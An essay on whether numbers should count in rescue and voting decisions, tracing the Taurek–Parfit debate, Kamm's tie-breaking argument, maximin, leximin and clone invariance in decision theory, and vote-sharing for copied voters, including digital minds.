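Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, discusses an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot in which six strangers will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, so that each of the six has an even chance of survival, and would do the same if David were up against fifty people instead of five.

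In the like-or-dislike model, this coin flip is the egalitarian rule run as a lottery. There are two outcomes, nobody likes both, and each gets a probability of one half. The table compares the coin flip with two alternatives.

| Method | David's chance | Chance of each of the others | Average deaths, 5 against 1 | Average deaths, 50 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group (utilitarian rule) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
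| Lottery in proportion to numbers (Nash product rule) | 1/6 or 1/51 | 5/6 or 50/51 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Coin toss (egalitarian rule) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 25.5 |

Taurek begins with a case in which David owns the drug. Most people would agree that David may use it to save himself without wronging any of the five. Taurek infers that a third party who owns the drug may also put David first, and therefore has no duty to save the five. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David may put his own life first, but a third party who loses nothing either way has no such excuse. Parfit adds that Taurek's inference also removes any duty to save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm, a result that Taurek accepts and most people would not.

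Taurek's deeper argument is that separate losses do not add up. If five people die, none of them loses more than David would lose, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. Taurek asks anyone who calls the five deaths worse to say for whom they are worse. He thinks adding up lives treats people like valuable objects in a burning house, where it makes sense to save five rather than one.

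Parfit answers that people already understand sums of suffering within one life. Someone might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering, although no one feels all of it. Taurek himself compares the intensity of different people's pains, so he cannot object that such comparisons make no sense. Taurek also holds that saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for everyone. Parfit replies that equal concern favors the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

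Parfit grants that there is a reason to toss a coin when a rescuer can save only one of two people, because the toss saves no fewer lives and gives both a chance. With five against one, he thinks there is still a reason to toss it, but a weaker one than the reason to save the five. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, takes a similar position and suggests that the reason to toss the coin may be stronger when the groups are nearly equal, such as 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001.

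### A boat that everyone has paid for

Budgets and broadcasting differ from the drug case because the people affected own the resource together. Taurek discusses such a case, in which a coastguard ship can evacuate only one end of a volcanic island. He allows that the captain may have a duty to sail to the larger group if the islanders would all have agreed to that policy in advance.

Suppose an eruption will trap 90 of 100 islanders at one end of the island and 10 at the other, only one group can be rescued, and nobody knows who will be where. Each islander has a 90 per cent chance of rescue if the policy is to save the larger group, compared with 50 per cent if a coin toss decides. Everyone therefore has a selfish reason to choose saving the larger group, even if they don't agree that more deaths are worse than fewer.

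The argument fails if the same ten people always live in the south, because the policy then gives them no chance. Taurek thinks that they could fairly hold out for equal benefits, a lower premium or compensation elsewhere. Parfit prefers the lower premium. If the five want a rescue service that will save them rather than David, they should pay David's share. Parfit argues that paying a share need not entitle David to an equal chance, and imagines that David stands to lose only an umbrella. It would be unfair to charge him for a service that always saves the five, but nobody would toss a coin between five lives and an umbrella.

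The same distinction applies to a city that votes on its budget every year. Residents who are sometimes in the majority and sometimes not can expect to do better under a rule that takes numbers into account. A resident who is outnumbered every time can expect nothing from the utilitarian rule, so she has the same complaint as the southerners. A proportional rule partly answers that complaint, since ten southerners would get what a tenth of the premiums could buy. It does not meet Taurek's standard, because each southerner would still pay as much as each northerner for a smaller benefit.

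### One more person on one side

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon defend saving the greater number without adding up losses. When a rescuer can save only one of two people, a coin toss seems right. If a third person could be saved along with one of them and the rescuer still tosses a coin, her presence changes nothing. But her life matters as much as the other two people's, and each of them made a difference to the decision. Since their claims balance, hers should break the tie.

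Strict participation makes the same demand of a voting rule, so the tie-breaking argument also counts against a rule that ignores duplicates.

Taurek can reply that the third person does get something, an even chance of survival, and that the rescuer gave her interests the same attention as everyone else's. To show that she must also change the odds, the argument needs the further premise that one more supporter breaks a tie, which social choice theorists call *positive responsiveness*. Someone who doubts that numbers count will doubt this premise too. A weaker premise, that she must make *some* difference, does not establish that the larger side should always win, because a lottery that gives the pair two chances in three also lets her make a difference.

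Leximin breaks ties in much the same way, because it considers numbers only when the worst-off are equally badly off. Somebody dies whatever the rescuer does, so leximin compares the numbers and favors saving the five, just as it picks the more popular option when a group can't mix outcomes. But if leximin compares each person's *chance* of survival, it ranks the coin toss, which gives everyone 1/2, above every other lottery.

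An egalitarian can therefore take either side of the debate, depending on whether they care about equal chances before the draw or equal results after it. Time-sharing and divided budgets avoid this ambiguity because people receive their shares. If a channel splits its airtime evenly between music and other programs, music fans get half of it, whereas a coin toss would give one side all of it.

### Rawls's positions

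Defenders of egalitarian rules often appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society should arrange its basic institutions to benefit its least advantaged members. Rawls compares representative positions, such as that of an unskilled worker, rather than individuals. The comparison does not depend on how many people hold each position, a property that looks much like clone invariance.

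The egalitarian rule resembles Rawls's principle only to a limited extent. For Rawls, income, wealth and opportunity determine a person's position, so a taste for chess does not create one. A position also covers a whole class of people, so his principle would not protect a lone dissenter in a vote on television programmes. Parfit notes that Rawls would not apply maximin to individuals.

Parfit's discussion of pain raises a related problem for applying maximin to single decisions. Suppose many people were in agony yesterday, while one other person had only minor pain. Today a doctor can spare either that one person a day of agony or each of the many a day of minor pain. If the doctor did nothing, the one person would be the worst off today, but over both days she would have suffered no more than the others. Parfit concludes that who is worst off depends on people's whole lives. By that standard,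 the egalitarian rule can misidentify who needs priority, since the chess player with little airtime may be the most fortunate person in town.

### Listing the same state twice

Decision theorists also arrived at clone invariance by asking how a single person should choose when she has no idea how likely the possible states of the world are. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951; published as a book chapter in 1954) compared rules for such choices by the conditions they satisfy. In a table with a row for each option and a column for each state, his *column duplication* condition requires that listing a column twice not change the ranking of the options.

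*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example that can be told as a choice between two plans. Plan A is worth 8 if the weather is dry and 2 if it is wet. Plan B is worth 1 if it is dry and 7 if it is wet. Someone then splits "wet" into "rain" and "snow", and each plan has the same value in rain as in snow.

| Rule | Dry, wet | Dry, rain, snow |
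|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, then the average | A (5 against 4) | B (5 against 4) |
| Maximin | A (2 against 1) | A (2 against 1) |

Averaging with equal probabilities gives wet weather a probability of 1/2 in one table and 2/3 in the other, although nobody has learned anything about the weather. Maximin compares options only by their worst results, so it selects A in both tables. In *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin (1979) holds that the condition that duplicating a state should not change the choice captures complete ignorance better than any other.

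If the columns stand for people instead of states, column duplication becomes clone invariance. Congar and Merlin (2009), in *A Characterization of the Maximin Rule in the Context of Voting*, make this translation for voters who rank the alternatives. They prove that any rule that ignores duplicates also treats all voters alike. To swap two voters' ballots, one can add newcomers with copies of both ballots, remove the original two voters, bring them back with each other's ballots, and remove the newcomers. Each step only adds or removes duplicates, so the result stays the same.

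Congar and Merlin think that the condition makes sense when a group wants a compromise or wants to protect a minority opinion. They also apply it to panels of experts, where the range of opinions may matter more than how many experts hold each. This is persuasive when the experts rely on the same evidence. If ten reviewers all rely on one laboratory test, their agreement is little better evidence than a single review. But the same reasoning does not show that ten residents who want a library should count as one, because their votes express what each of them wants and are not evidence about a common fact.

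### What a ranking has to give up

Ignoring duplicates completely has a serious drawback if the rule must also rank every pair of options. Maskin restates a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz about consistent rankings that ignore duplicate states and the labels on states, and that never prefer an option to one that is at least as good in every state. Such a ranking can depend only on each option's best and worst result. If we treat the 1,000 people in a town as the states, the ranking would not distinguish between giving 999 people everything they want and one person nothing, and giving one person everything and 999 people nothing.

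Leximin avoids this result by giving up part of the condition. Maskin shows that it satisfies only a weaker version, under which duplicates have no effect if no result of one option is exactly as good as any result of another. In that case the worst results differ, so leximin compares only those and the number of duplicates doesn't matter. Maskin proves that leximin is the only rule that meets this weaker version, prefers any option that is better in some state and worse in none, and satisfies a few other conditions, including mild pessimism. With the full version and a weaker dominance requirement, the only such rule is maximin.

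Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, compare both rules with a third, the *protective criterion*. It sets aside the states in which two options give equally good results, then prefers the option whose worst remaining result is better. Repeating a state cannot change which result is worst, so this criterion ignores duplicates.

The weakness of DiscriMin is that its rankings can be inconsistent. *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (Fortemps and Pirlot, 2004) gives an example with three options whose results in two states are (0.8, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4). The first ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, because the worst result of each option is 0.4. But the first beats the third, because DiscriMin ignores the second state, where both get 0.4, and 0.8 beats 0.5 in the first state.

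| Rule | Ignores duplicates | Prefers an option that is better in some state and worse in none | Ranks options consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | yes | no | yes |
| Leximin | no | yes | yes |
| Protective criterion | yes | yes | no |

Gustafsson proves that no rule can have all three properties if it also treats equally uncertain states alike and keeps its ranking of the existing options when another is added. The proof applies equally to people. Suppose a rescuer can save A alone, B and C together, or A and B together.

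1. If only A and B were in danger, saving A and saving B would tie. C has the same stake as B in the choice between saving A and saving B and C, so a rule that ignores duplicates still gives a tie.
2. Saving B and C ties with saving A and B, since the two options differ only in whether C or A survives.
3. Saving A alone must therefore tie with saving A and B, which is absurd because the latter also saves B and harms nobody.

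Kamm uses similar steps to argue for saving the greater number. Saving A is as good as saving B, and saving B and C is better than saving B, so saving B and C is better than saving A. Taurek admits in a footnote that it is not obvious how his view would handle overlapping groups. If he tosses a coin whenever each option would save someone the other would not, he follows the protective criterion, and his choices are inconsistent in the same way. Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, also argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices.

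The egalitarian rule avoids this conflict when the group can mix outcomes, because it only has to pick the best mixture. Its list of utilities is max-min fair, so any alternative that raises one person's utility must lower that of someone who had no more. So among the people whose utility changes, at least one of those with the lowest utility under the egalitarian list must lose. The egalitarian list therefore beats every alternative under both the protective criterion and leximin, and inconsistent rankings among the other alternatives don't affect the choice.

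### Are two people like two descriptions of the weather?

A decision rule can ignore duplicate states because their number is arbitrary. A table could list "wet" as one state or split it into rain on Monday and rain on Tuesday without any change in the facts. But two residents who both want a library are two people however the table describes them, and each gains if the city builds it.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warns against moving too quickly between maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices. He calls them "two very different things" and says that his reasons for the first do not depend on the second.

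Knowing how many people share each preference can also remove the ignorance that the duplication condition assumes. Suppose a resident who does not know her own tastes must choose a schedule for the channel with 59 sport fans, 40 music fans and one chess player. If she is equally likely to be any of the hundred, she has a 59 per cent chance of liking sport. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend utilitarianism. Ignoring the numbers would make sense only if she did not know them or had some reason to set them aside.

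The analogy does hold when voters are units that someone can divide at will. If a trade association gives each member company one vote, a company could split into ten subsidiaries and cast ten votes without adding a new interest. The number of voters then depends partly on how we describe them, as the number of weather states does. But counting identical ballots as one would also merge independent companies that happen to agree. Giving each owner one vote would solve the problem more precisely.

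### When someone can make more voters

The strongest practical worry about counting how many people share a preference is that someone can gain influence by recruiting more voters. A member of a small club might pay the fees of dozens of friends so that together they can outvote everyone else at the annual meeting. The friends are real people, unlike fake accounts, but one person has still bought most of the votes.

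Suppose a channel serves 99 music fans and one sport fan, who then makes 999 copies of herself. The table shows sport's share of the airtime under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to numbers | 1% | 91% |
| Egalitarian rule | 50% | 50% |
| In proportion to numbers, with the original and her copies sharing one vote | 1% | 1% |

The egalitarian rule removes the incentive to make exact copies, but it does so by giving the sport fan half the airtime even before anyone makes copies. Having an agent and its copies share one vote removes the same incentive and keeps the proportional result.

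In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss vote-sharing for digital minds, which would be easy to copy. They expect that if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change to stop people from winning elections by creating "voting-clones", perhaps by making the creator share voting power with the copies. They argue that if such a change would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds.

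Vote-sharing has a moral drawback if the copies have interests of their own. After the copying, a thousand individuals would enjoy the sports programmes, and the rule would give them 1 per cent of the airtime because of something that only one of them did. A group could reduce this problem by limiting copying in advance, or by making copies share a vote but counting each of them when it hands out essentials such as food or medical care.

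The egalitarian rule cannot distinguish copies from people who simply agree, because one resident and her 999 copies cast the same ballots as a thousand residents who came to like sport independently. To discount the copies but still count each independent supporter, a group needs to know which voters are copies as well as what they want.
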